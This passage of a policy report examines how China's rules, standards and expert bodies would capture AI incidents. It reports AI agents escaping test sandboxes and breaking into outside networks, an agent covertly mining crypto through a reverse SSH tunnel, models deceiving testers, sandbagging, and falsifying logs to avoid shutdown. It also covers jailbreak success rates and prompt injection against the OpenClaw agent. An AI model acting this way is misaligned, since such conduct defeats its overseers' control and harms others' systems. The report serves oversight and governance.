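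Two events of summer 2026 resemble the third example. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. TC260 may have had the July intrusion in mind, but it doesn't say so. Because a British institute ran the Kimi test, the Chinese model's failure became known without going through any reporting route in China.

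A second box, on cyberattacks, describes similar behaviour in studies and tests, where advanced models repeatedly completed simulated attacks with many steps, broke through the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks. TC260 warns that when safeguards and monitoring are too weak, a model's faulty reasoning can lead directly to real operations.

### Grading risks and managing agents

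Framework 3.0 grades a risk by where people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A company should then match its precautions to the grade. A model that summarises meeting notes for one office would presumably rank low. If the same model controlled equipment at many power stations, the setting and the scale would both raise its grade.

These grades describe what could go wrong, so a company can assign them before anything has happened. Incident grades measure the harm afterwards. A system with a low risk grade can still have a severe incident, such as a leak of a million users' data.

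The appendix on agents, called a risk management framework, takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese version, while the appendix on grading takes up three. It is part of a larger effort that includes a 90-page report on agents, which TC260 published earlier in 2026 and AI Safety in China summarised. The report examined how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and identified 11 security threats with measures against each.

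The 90-page report mostly concerns everyday failures, such as data leaks, agents that use tools without permission, and errors that spread from one system to the next. Some of its measures, such as limits on what an agent may do by itself and ways for people to intervene in the system, would also help with an agent that resisted control. These measures would help a company contain an incident, but the authorities would not learn of it through them alone.

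### Monitoring, sharing information and cooperation

Framework 3.0 calls for laws and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. This closely follows the Politburo's language of April 2025. It is a statement of principle and does not specify which agency would do the monitoring or what information companies would have to send to that agency.

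TC260 sets out its broader governance measures in section 4, under five headings: overall policy design, capacity, regulatory sandboxes, safety management and consensus. In a regulatory sandbox, companies can test new technology under controlled conditions, and the authorities tolerate some mistakes. Regulators could learn about near misses this way, because companies would have less reason to hide failures that officials had agreed to tolerate. Section 5 has separate guidelines for people who develop models, deploy applications, operate them and use them.

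According to CCTV News, the government is to improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring and assessment. Companies are to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, and maintain emergency procedures for finding and fixing problems. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies adds that assessment should combine a company's own tests, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A third party could catch failures that a company had missed or chosen not to disclose.

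Tang's suggestion for sharing information about incidents is more concrete. Industry associations could publish collections of cases and pass details of incidents, official notices and other shareable knowledge to security firms and their customers. A company could then learn that another firm's agent had deleted customer records, even if the public never heard about it. Tang was not describing an existing database, and the idea would depend on companies telling an association about their failures.

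Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, told CCTV that China still needs regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of AI safeguards. Until such tests exist, monitoring will miss some of the problems the Framework describes.

TC260 wants countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, with the World AI Cooperation Organization in a leading role. It also wants common guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. Its principle on international cooperation does not mention exchanging incident reports, but some commentary addresses the idea more directly. For instance, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) calls for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers can share safety information.

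Wen told CCTV that major countries need to build mutual trust and learn from each other's governance, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Common standards could help, because two governments that classify AI failures in the same way could compare their figures if they decided to share them.

### The emergency response guide

TC260 adopted its guide to emergency response for generative AI services on 15 September 2025, the day it released Framework 2.0, and published the guide on 22 September. The guide is for AI providers and the government departments that respond to incidents. It implements the 2023 Measures on generative AI, so it does not obviously cover a model that a company uses only internally.

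AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Content security | A model produces illegal or harmful information, or explains hacking or data theft techniques |
| Data security | Someone leaks data, tampers with it or poisons it |
| Cyberattack | An attacker alters the model or overloads the service until it stops working |

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories instead. The difference probably comes from an older standard. According to LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), TC260 took the guide's categories from GB/T 20986-2023, the general standard for cybersecurity incidents. LexisNexis China names the same three types as AI Safety in China and adds "among others".

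A company grades an incident from Level 4 (least severe) to Level 1 (most severe), based on the importance of the affected service and data, the business loss and the harm to society. For example, AI-generated misinformation that threatens national security on a large scale would be Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2.

If the Guangzhou chatbot company from the earlier examples followed the guide, it would go through four stages:

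1. **Preparation.** The company writes a response strategy and separate plans for different types and grades of incident. It appoints a response team, trains its staff and holds drills. Its engineers maintain lists of keywords, test questions and known risks, secure the system's settings and arrange outside help.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Software watches what users type, what the model answers, the model's parameters and the traffic on the system. It alerts staff automatically when something looks wrong.
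3. **Response.** The team assesses the incident, gives it a grade and activates the matching plan. It investigates the cause and contains the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. It then restores the service and tests it.
4. **Review and improvement.** The company audits its response, records what it learned, and updates its plans, manuals and training.

Reporting is part of the third stage. According to Digital Policy Alert, the company should report incidents of Level 3 or above immediately and less serious ones through a routine procedure. Any duty to notify regulators comes from a binding rule, such as the 2025 Measures or Article 14 of the 2023 Measures, although AI Safety in China describes the guidance itself as requiring notification.

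Suppose an update causes the chatbot to recommend dangerous doses of a common medicine. Its servers work normally and nobody has attacked it, so the 2025 Measures probably do not apply. Under the guide, the company could treat the wrong doses as a content incident, because the national standard on generative AI security lists grossly unscientific medical answers as a risk. It would suspend medical answers, find out what the update had changed, and retrain and test the model. If the harm was serious enough for Level 3, it would also inform the authorities at once.

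*China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes a similar case in the December 2024 draft of TC260's guide. In that example, an AI system produced misleading medical information, and the provider had to stop the information from spreading and correct the error. Other examples in the draft involved discriminatory content and false information. The guide therefore seems to cover some ordinary AI malfunctions that the cybersecurity rules miss.

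The guide is much weaker on the behaviour in Framework 3.0's first box. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks, and nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. If a coding agent disabled its shutdown script during a test, a company using the guide would have no obvious category for the event. Even an agent breaking into another firm's network would be hard to classify, because the guide's examples of cyberattacks are attacks on the AI service. The other firm might have to report the intrusion under the 2025 Measures, but it may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

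One can also read the guide mainly as an extension of censorship. Trivium China, a research firm, titled its summary *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025). The title fairly describes the first type of incident, and Chinese providers already have keyword lists and test questions for political content. But data leaks and tampered models are technical problems in any political system. The response team, monitoring and reviews would help with those too, and AI Safety in China expects companies and officials to gain experience they could later apply to more dangerous failures.

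### How the grades compare with cybersecurity incidents

The AI guide and the 2025 Measures are both based on the standard GB/T 20986-2023, and both have four grades. The guide's third-highest grade, which AI Safety in China translates as "significant", corresponds to "relatively major" in the 2025 Measures.

| | AI emergency response guide | 2025 Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding |
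| Events covered | Incidents in generative AI services, including harmful content | Cybersecurity incidents on any network in China |
| Basis for the grade | Importance of the service and data, business loss, social harm | Mostly numerical conditions, such as the number of people whose data leaks |
| Incidents to report at once | Level 3 and above | Relatively major and above |
| Time for the first report | "Immediate" | One, two or four hours, depending on the operator |

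For a data leak, the two scales should usually give similar results. A leak of 12 million users' records would be a major incident under the 2025 Measures, and the guide's example of a mass leak is at the same level. The company would follow the binding deadline even if the two levels differed.

The scales can grade content incidents very differently. If a chatbot spread false information across the country without any attack or technical fault, the incident could reach Level 1 under the guide. It might have no grade under the 2025 Measures, because their conditions on illegal content apply when an attacker has altered a website or platform. Officials could still use the general clause on threats to national security, but they would first have to treat the event as a cybersecurity incident.

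The reverse can happen with outages. The 2025 Measures grade an outage of critical infrastructure by its length in minutes, while a company using the guide has to judge the importance of its service and the harm the outage caused. The company can then consider injuries, which the numerical conditions leave out, but it can also more easily choose a low grade and avoid having to report immediately.

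MIIT has a third scale with the same four grades, set out in its trial plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*. It grades incidents by their effects on national security, company networks, production and the economy. Unlike the 2025 Measures, the plan defines incidents to include harm to the rights of a single person or company. Anyone told that a Chinese AI company has had a "major" incident would therefore need to know which scale the company used.

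### Standards and legislation in late 2026

Chinese officials have recently promoted their approach to AI risk through international standards. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees standards, presented a proposed international standard on responding to the risks of generative AI. China is drafting it with several other countries. Xinhua calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI and mentions deepfakes and poisoned models among the risks. In a separate report that day, Xinhua said China has led the development of 78 international AI standards.

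The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, is working on guidelines for managing security incidents in generative AI services. MIIT submitted the ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) in August with a Chinese state-owned telecommunications group, the phone maker Vivo and a South Korean university, for a meeting that began on 7 September. The guidelines' subject is close to that of TC260's emergency response guide, so they could include parts of the Chinese approach. If the ITU adopts them, companies in different countries could use the same terms for AI incidents, although common terms would not oblige anyone to report one.

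Progress on legislation is harder to judge. In 2025, AI Safety in China concluded from the government's legislative plans that there was no rush to pass a general AI law. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. But research is an early stage, and Sun announced no bill or date. Xinhua's report on the November press conference covers only standards.

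Academics have gone further than the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered expert drafts of an AI law in October 2026. Such drafts have no official status, but some of the experts who write them advise on policy. Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led work on two earlier drafts, published an article in *Science* in 2025 with colleagues from universities and companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to *AI Safety in China*, the group wanted to simplify China's existing AI rules, possibly through a single law. It also wanted more caution with the most advanced models and more evidence of safety from their developers.

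### Early versions of binding rules, or only a list of concerns

TC260's texts may show what the government will later require, as they did with generative AI security and content labelling. The emergency response guide already has grades, procedures and a threshold for immediate reports, so a regulator could base a binding rule on it.

However, the Framework may partly substitute for binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence over AI policy. The updates let the CAC respond quickly to new technology without imposing new duties on an industry that the government wants to grow. On this view, a fourth edition in 2027 would be more likely than a law based on the third.

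Whether TC260's guidance becomes a standard has so far depended on the subject. Guidance on illegal content, training data and labelling became standards quickly, because the CAC already regulated these things and companies already had systems for them. Loss of control has been in the Framework since September 2024, but the emergency response guide of September 2025 left it out. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk in their opinions on agents, but those opinions are not binding either. China does not seem close to requiring reports of models that resist shutdown or escape from tests. If it does introduce such a requirement, it will probably start with agents in sensitive sectors, for which the same opinions include plans for stricter controls.

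For now, neither text gives the authorities regular data on AI failures. A company that follows the guide will have alerts, investigation records and reviews of past incidents, but it keeps most of them to itself unless officials ask. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law gives the CAC no basis for requiring reports of every type of AI failure. A general AI law could provide one if its drafters included incident reporting.

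## The China AI Safety and Development Association

CnAISDA is a network of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. No known rule requires companies to report incidents to it, and it cannot compel developers to hand over data. But several of its members test AI models themselves, so they know about dangerous weaknesses that the reporting rules do not cover.

### From Bletchley Park to Paris

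In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced AI. China attended and signed the summit's declaration. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how a small group of Chinese experts with government connections then worked towards a Chinese counterpart.

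In July 2024 the Party leadership made a supervision system for AI safety one of its policy goals. It did not mention an institute, but groups in Beijing and Shanghai began setting up organisations that seemed to compete to become China's AI safety institute. That November the existing AI safety institutes held the first meeting of an international network with ten members. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that China missed out at least partly because it had no institute to send.

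CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University professor who chaired the event, introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

At the launch, CnAISDA presented six proposals for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English. In the English text of the third proposal, CnAISDA asks scientists and governments to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic risks. In the Chinese text, it asks them to give early warning of such systems, which is closer to an alert about a particular model. Neither version specifies who would send or receive the warning. In another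 proposal, CnAISDA supports information sharing between researchers, companies and governments, but on standards, regulation and research rather than incidents.

### The Chinese name

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name drops "research", replaces "network" with "association" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues think the organisers may have changed the word order to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. The organisers may also have avoided "network" because an International Network of AI Safety Institutes already existed.

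The Chinese name describes CnAISDA better than the English one. CnAISDA is a group of existing, cooperating research bodies, while "association" could suggest a separate organisation with its own staff.

### Members, leading figures and ministries

DigiChina listed eight members just before the Paris summit, and the organisers named the same eight in July 2026:

| Member | Role or relevant work |
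|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Provides CnAISDA's address and phone number, develops safety tests |
| Peking University | Its researchers have found flaws in a DeepSeek model |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under MIIT that regularly tests AI models |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Research and services for government and industry, also under MIIT |
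| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that tests models for severe risks |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research centre that also evaluates models |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI, including its ethics and safety |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Helped organise the Paris launch |

The best-known figures are Andrew Yao, who is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation, who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, promoted CnAISDA in Paris and in the press, although its website did not list her. The website named ten experts without giving their roles, and DigiChina found no director.

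Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but for months no official confirmed this. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), confirmed it at a conference in July 2025. It is still unclear which part of the government, if any, supervises the network.

MIIT has the most visible connection to CnAISDA, through CAICT and CCID. None of the eight members belongs to the CAC, which runs the filing systems and receives most companies' incident reports. CNCERT/CC is not a member either. CnAISDA therefore has no obvious way to see those reports.

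### Conferences, company commitments and standards

CnAISDA mostly brings people together and represents China abroad, which makes it a possible contact point for foreign governments. Its first large event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI calls the session the conference's first plenary devoted explicitly to safety.

At that session CnAISDA released a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The companies promise, among other things, to have safety teams, test their models and be open about how the models work. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international dialogue and sharing good practice in assessing and reducing risks. As Concordia AI summarises them, none of the seven requires a company to report incidents.

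CAICT's website listed 22 signatories, the original 17 and five new ones. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek, one of the original 17, did not take part in the second round. The website also describes 43 practices for carrying out the commitments, but too generally to show what any one company does.

On 18 July, at the 2026 conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening meeting on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) summarises the talks. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) and on automating the evaluation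 of advanced models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks.

Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. Participants also discussed how countries could recognise each other's safety standards and what role institutes like CnAISDA should have. The published summary contains no test results and does not mention incident reporting.

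### Why incident reports go elsewhere

There is no sign that CnAISDA runs a hotline or database for AI incidents, and it would struggle to operate one. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. AI Frontiers came to the same conclusion later that year, and no one has announced a change since.

If the Guangzhou chatbot company from the earlier examples told CnAISDA about its data leak, it would still have to report to the Guangdong cyberspace office. Telling CnAISDA could be risky, because the network has no official duty to keep the information confidential. A company that wanted technical help would do better to approach one of its members directly.

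The same applies to failures that no rule clearly covers. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has worked on proposals for an AI law, said in an interview that China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said the regulation of advanced AI relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government". A researcher who followed this principle would report such a failure to a ministry or the CAC.

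### What the members learn from their own tests

Chinese developers publish little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine of those models had results published by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders have to rely heavily on independent testers. Several of the most important testers in China belong to CnAISDA.

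CAICT, for example, tested 15 open-source AI models that write software: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They checked for ordinary errors and for whether the models would help with cyberattacks. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

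AI Safety in China gives the main findings, which CAICT published in full in November 2025:

- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes.
- When testers used advanced techniques to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.
- The models resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

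These results are near misses rather than incidents, since the testers did not attack anyone. But if criminals later used one of the high-risk models to break into a hospital, CAICT could tell investigating officials which safeguards had already failed. The public would find this harder to work out, because CAICT anonymises most of its results. The models are more than a year old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Chinese companies offer now.

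In February 2026, CAICT released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark, adding deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and agent safety. The year's first results covered agents that run on a user's own device. They produced little harmful content. But many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks, as AI Safety in China reports. The tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks.

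Companies register for CAICT's tests voluntarily and can earn a certificate, which probably helps them win customers. A developer that suspects its model will do badly can choose not to register. CAICT can still download and test the model if it is open-weight, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine a model used only internally.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory concentrates more on severe risks. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, along with tests of 18 Chinese and foreign models. The tests covered dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, deceiving people and making copies of themselves.

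The laboratory also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that uses several connected computers and real defences. Seven leading models managed some simple attacks, did much worse on complex networks and never got past the defences. The researchers concluded in 2025 that such models were not yet a serious threat, but the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 has made that conclusion out of date.

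Other members have found individual flaws. ChinAI reports that Peking University researchers found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. In 2026 CAICT and two universities published a vulnerability in the agent OpenClaw, along with a fix.

CnAISDA does not appear to collect these findings in one place. Each member decides what to publish. If members share the most sensitive details at all, they probably share them with their own ministry or the developer. Some relevant work also takes place outside the network. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, seems to test Chinese models but was not among the eight members.

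### Comparison with the British and American institutes

Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, is part of the government and employs its own researchers. Singer and colleagues report that it began with an annual budget of £50 million (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff. The American institute is part of the Department of Commerce, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept many of its main functions. CnAISDA's structure is closer to that of the institutes in Canada, France and India, which also rely on existing organisations.

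CnAISDA differs from the British and American institutes mainly in capacity, not legal power. Those institutes also began without the power to force companies to hand over models, and they test in cooperation with developers. But they have government employees who can run tests, such as the British institute's test of Kimi K3, and brief ministers on the results. CnAISDA is not known to have run any tests itself, though its members have.

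The CAC can demand access to an unfiltered model, but its published tests mostly concern prohibited content. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory test for more of the dangerous abilities that interest foreign institutes, but they lack the power to demand such access. A Chinese institute that had this power and ran these tests would be in a stronger position than its British or American counterpart.

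### A diplomatic front or a source of influence

Good evidence suggests that CnAISDA exists mainly for foreign audiences. It launched in Paris, and in 2025 its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it largely because China wanted a part in international discussions. The government also has more urgent concerns than CnAISDA's. Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Even CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in its November 2025 report, because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

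The opposing argument is that people matter more than formal powers in Chinese policymaking. Academics such as Xue regularly advise senior officials, and Singer and colleagues saw signs of CnAISDA's influence in the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. The session is fairly weak evidence, because the expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA.

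Work on standards provides stronger evidence. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair. The vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and representatives of CNCERT/CC and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. People from two CnAISDA members therefore help write standards with bodies that handle cyber incidents and investigate crime. TC260's priorities for 2026 include assessing the maturity of companies' AI safety work, which was also the subject of Xu's talk at the CnAISDA meeting in July.

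The members' experts thus have real influence, but they would have much of it without CnAISDA. The government is also developing other sources of technical advice. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have started building their own benchmark for problems such as data leaks and invented answers. If CnAISDA's experts want companies to report dangerous test results, their best opportunity is probably the TC260 working group, although incident reporting was not among the group's published priorities for 2026.

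## Which AI failures would reach the authorities

None of the four AI failures in this table would be certain to reach the Chinese authorities under the binding rules. Answers marked "inferred" are not stated directly in any rule but follow from what the rules cover.

| Failure | Duty to report | Who hears, and when | What someone records | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its evaluators in a company's internal test | None (inferred) | Nobody outside the company | Test results, if the company keeps them | Nothing, unless the researchers publish |
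| An agent leaves its test environment and enters another organisation's system | The victim must report if the harm is at least relatively major. The developer probably has no duty (inferred) | Usually the provincial cyberspace office, within four hours, and the police at once if the victim suspects a crime | The harm, the attack path and a likely cause, but not necessarily the model | Nothing, unless the victim or the developer announces it |
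| A user abroad gets dangerous biological help from a downloaded Chinese model | None (inferred) | Nobody in China | Possibly only files on the user's own computer | Whatever the user or foreign investigators disclose |
| A popular assistant gives harmful advice to many people, without a security breach | The company must report if the advice is illegal content. Otherwise none (inferred) | The "competent departments", with no deadline | Complaints and the company's own logs | Mostly what users say themselves |

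### A model that deceives its testers

The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that, in tests, agents running on Chinese models have learnt to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure. Benchmark.pl's *Agentowa AI w Chinach potrafi kłamać i ukrywać porażki. Zupełnie jak amerykańska* (2026), which draws on a Reuters account of more than 200 documents, adds that models lied about their abilities and hid that they had not completed tasks.

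Some of the evidence comes from a Chinese study described in AI Safety in China. Researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the phone company China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents falsified logs and hid errors to keep running when there were signs that someone might shut them down.

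Suppose the Guangzhou chatbot company from the earlier examples discovers that its next model deliberately does badly on tests of hacking ability. None of the reporting rules clearly applies, because the model has not harmed a network or any data, the public can't use it yet, and its deception is arguably not a software flaw. The rules don't mention deceptive test results. A regulator could try to stretch one of them to cover this case, but the company would have a good case for not reporting the result.

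It could probably also leave the result out when it files the model, because the 31 risks covered by the safety assessment don't include deceiving testers.

One newer set of rules does make companies examine their own research. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, according to AI Safety in China. A committee reviews each project before it starts, and experts review certain high-risk projects a second time. But this review happens too early to cover behaviour seen during the project, such as a model deceiving a tester.

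### An agent that breaks into another organisation

The best-documented Chinese escape involved ROME, an agent that a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to and opened a "reverse SSH tunnel", a hidden connection from inside the system to an outside computer. The company's security alarms alerted the researchers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on ROME, describes the software that ran the agent's tasks as providing "secure, sandboxed environments".

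ROME used its developers' own computing power, and there is no sign that it damaged anyone else's system. Under the 2025 Measures, such an event would probably be a general incident at most, so the company would not have to report it. It isn't known whether the researchers told the authorities.

The public learned about ROME because the team wrote about it in a paper dated December 2025. The story reached the news in March 2026, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, then added it to its online monitor of AI incidents. The entry, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), has an AI-generated summary. The entry's explanation of why the event qualifies refers to an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot. A database that relies on news articles can't replace a report from the developer.

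A more serious escape happened in the United States in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the models to look for software vulnerabilities in a closed test. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a Chinese company this way, the company would have to report the intrusion if it was serious enough. The company would probably also call the police, since the break-in would look like ordinary hacking.

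It is less clear whether the developer must report. Article 2, in China Law Library's translation, requires network operators to report "any cybersecurity incidents", which could include incidents they cause on someone else's network. But a report has to describe the affected system, the damage and how the operator has preserved the scene, and usually only the victim knows these things. The Measures therefore seem to place the duty on the victim. The developer might still have to inform the police of a suspected crime, although a break-in that no person intended may not be a crime.

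The authorities could receive a report about an attack by an unknown attacker within four hours, while the only company that knew which model was responsible did not report it. If the victim were abroad, there might be no report in China, because the Measures apply to networks in China.

### Biological help from a downloaded model

In January 2025 the security company Kela got DeepSeek to produce instructions for making bombs and untraceable toxins, according to Fortune (2025). Kela was testing the model, so this was a near miss. It would be more dangerous if a user in another country downloaded the weights of a Chinese model, ran the model on a private computer and asked it for help growing a pathogen.

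The developer would not see this conversation. Even if it heard about the conversation later, it seems to have no duty to report it, because the 2023 Measures cover only services for the public in mainland China and no network in China would have been harmed. This is again an inference, since none of the rules addresses what people abroad do with downloaded models.

If a foreign researcher told the developer about the dangerous answers, and the developer then found that its chatbot in China gave them too, it would probably have to report them as illegal content under Article 14. But that report would concern the chatbot in China, and would not need to mention the user abroad or the copies of the model that other people had already downloaded.

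Chinese officials do collect reports of flaws in the software that people use to run such models. CNVD's *Ollama未授权访问漏洞* (2025), an entry in the China National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Ollama, a popular tool for running models such as DeepSeek's. By default, Ollama did not require a password, so a remote attacker could steal a model, feed it false information or use up the victim's computing power. Existing vulnerability databases suit this kind of flaw well, because it is in an identifiable program that a developer can fix, but they are poorly suited to recording that a model will help someone with a pathogen.

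### Harmful advice from a popular assistant

There is no well-documented Chinese case of a chatbot harming many people through bad advice, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the faulty update from the earlier example leads the Guangzhou chatbot to recommend dangerous doses of a medicine to thousands of users.

The company could treat the answers as ordinary errors rather than illegal content and, since TC260's emergency response guide is voluntary, tell no one.

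Officials can also learn of failures through complaints. Article 15 of the 2023 Measures, in AGORA's copy, requires providers to set up an easy way to complain and to publish how quickly they respond. Article 18 gives users the right to complain directly to the authorities if a service breaks the rules. The Measures don't require providers to pass on the complaints they receive.

Most complaints would probably go to the company that provides the AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported a problem with a product. They told the shop or service provider 81% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. Chinese users may behave differently, but someone who falls ill after a chatbot gives them the wrong dose would first have to realise that the chatbot was to blame.

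### DeepSeek's open database

The rules should work much better for a data leak than for any of these four failures. But the public may still learn little about a leak, as a real one at DeepSeek shows.

In January 2025 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's systems. They listed about 30 of its internet addresses and noticed two unusual open ports, which are numbered entry points to a computer. Within minutes they had found a database behind the ports that anyone could open and control without a password. It held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January, including users' conversations in plain text and the secret keys that programs use to connect to DeepSeek's services. Wiz told DeepSeek, which quickly closed off access.

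The 2025 Measures were not yet in force, but DeepSeek probably still had to tell the authorities under the older laws that Mayer Brown lists, even if it did not know whether anyone besides Wiz had seen the data. The Cybersecurity Law set no deadline in hours for reporting.

It is unclear whether the 2025 Measures would have required DeepSeek to report the leak within four hours. A leak becomes "relatively major" when it affects a million people, and a million log entries could come from far fewer users. If they did, the four-hour deadline would not have applied unless the leak met another condition.

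No Chinese authority is known to have commented on the exposure. DeepSeek may have reported it privately, or officials may have contacted the company after reading the news. Foreign regulators were more visible. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) links the leak to inquiries in Italy and Australia. However, this summary is also AI-generated, and the regulators may have had broader concerns about DeepSeek's use of personal data.

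Chinese authorities did warn the public about criminals who used DeepSeek's name. In April 2025 a national platform for analysing viruses found a fake DeepSeek app for Android phones. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *“DeepSeek”仿冒 AI 工具传播木马病毒紧急风险通告* (2025) passed the warning to the university's staff and students. The app asked users to install an "update" that stole their private data. The platform also found fake versions for Windows and Mac, for which DeepSeek had not yet released an app. DeepSeek was a victim, so the warning did not embarrass the company.

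### The OpenClaw warnings

The authorities said much more about OpenClaw in 2026. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, that can control files, run commands and send messages on a user's computer. Its use grew rapidly in China. Tencent and ByteDance helped customers run it on their cloud platforms, and several local governments offered financial support for projects like it.

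On 10 March CNCERT/CC issued a public alert. According to Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026), the centre had found that people's improper installation and use of the agent had already led to several cases with serious security risks. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) lists three causes of the existing cases:

- **Prompt injection.** An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the page. It may then reveal the user's keys.
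- **Operational errors.** The agent misunderstands a request. It might delete emails or important production data, as Global Times explains.
- **Malicious plug-ins.** Add-on software steals keys or lets an attacker take control of the computer.

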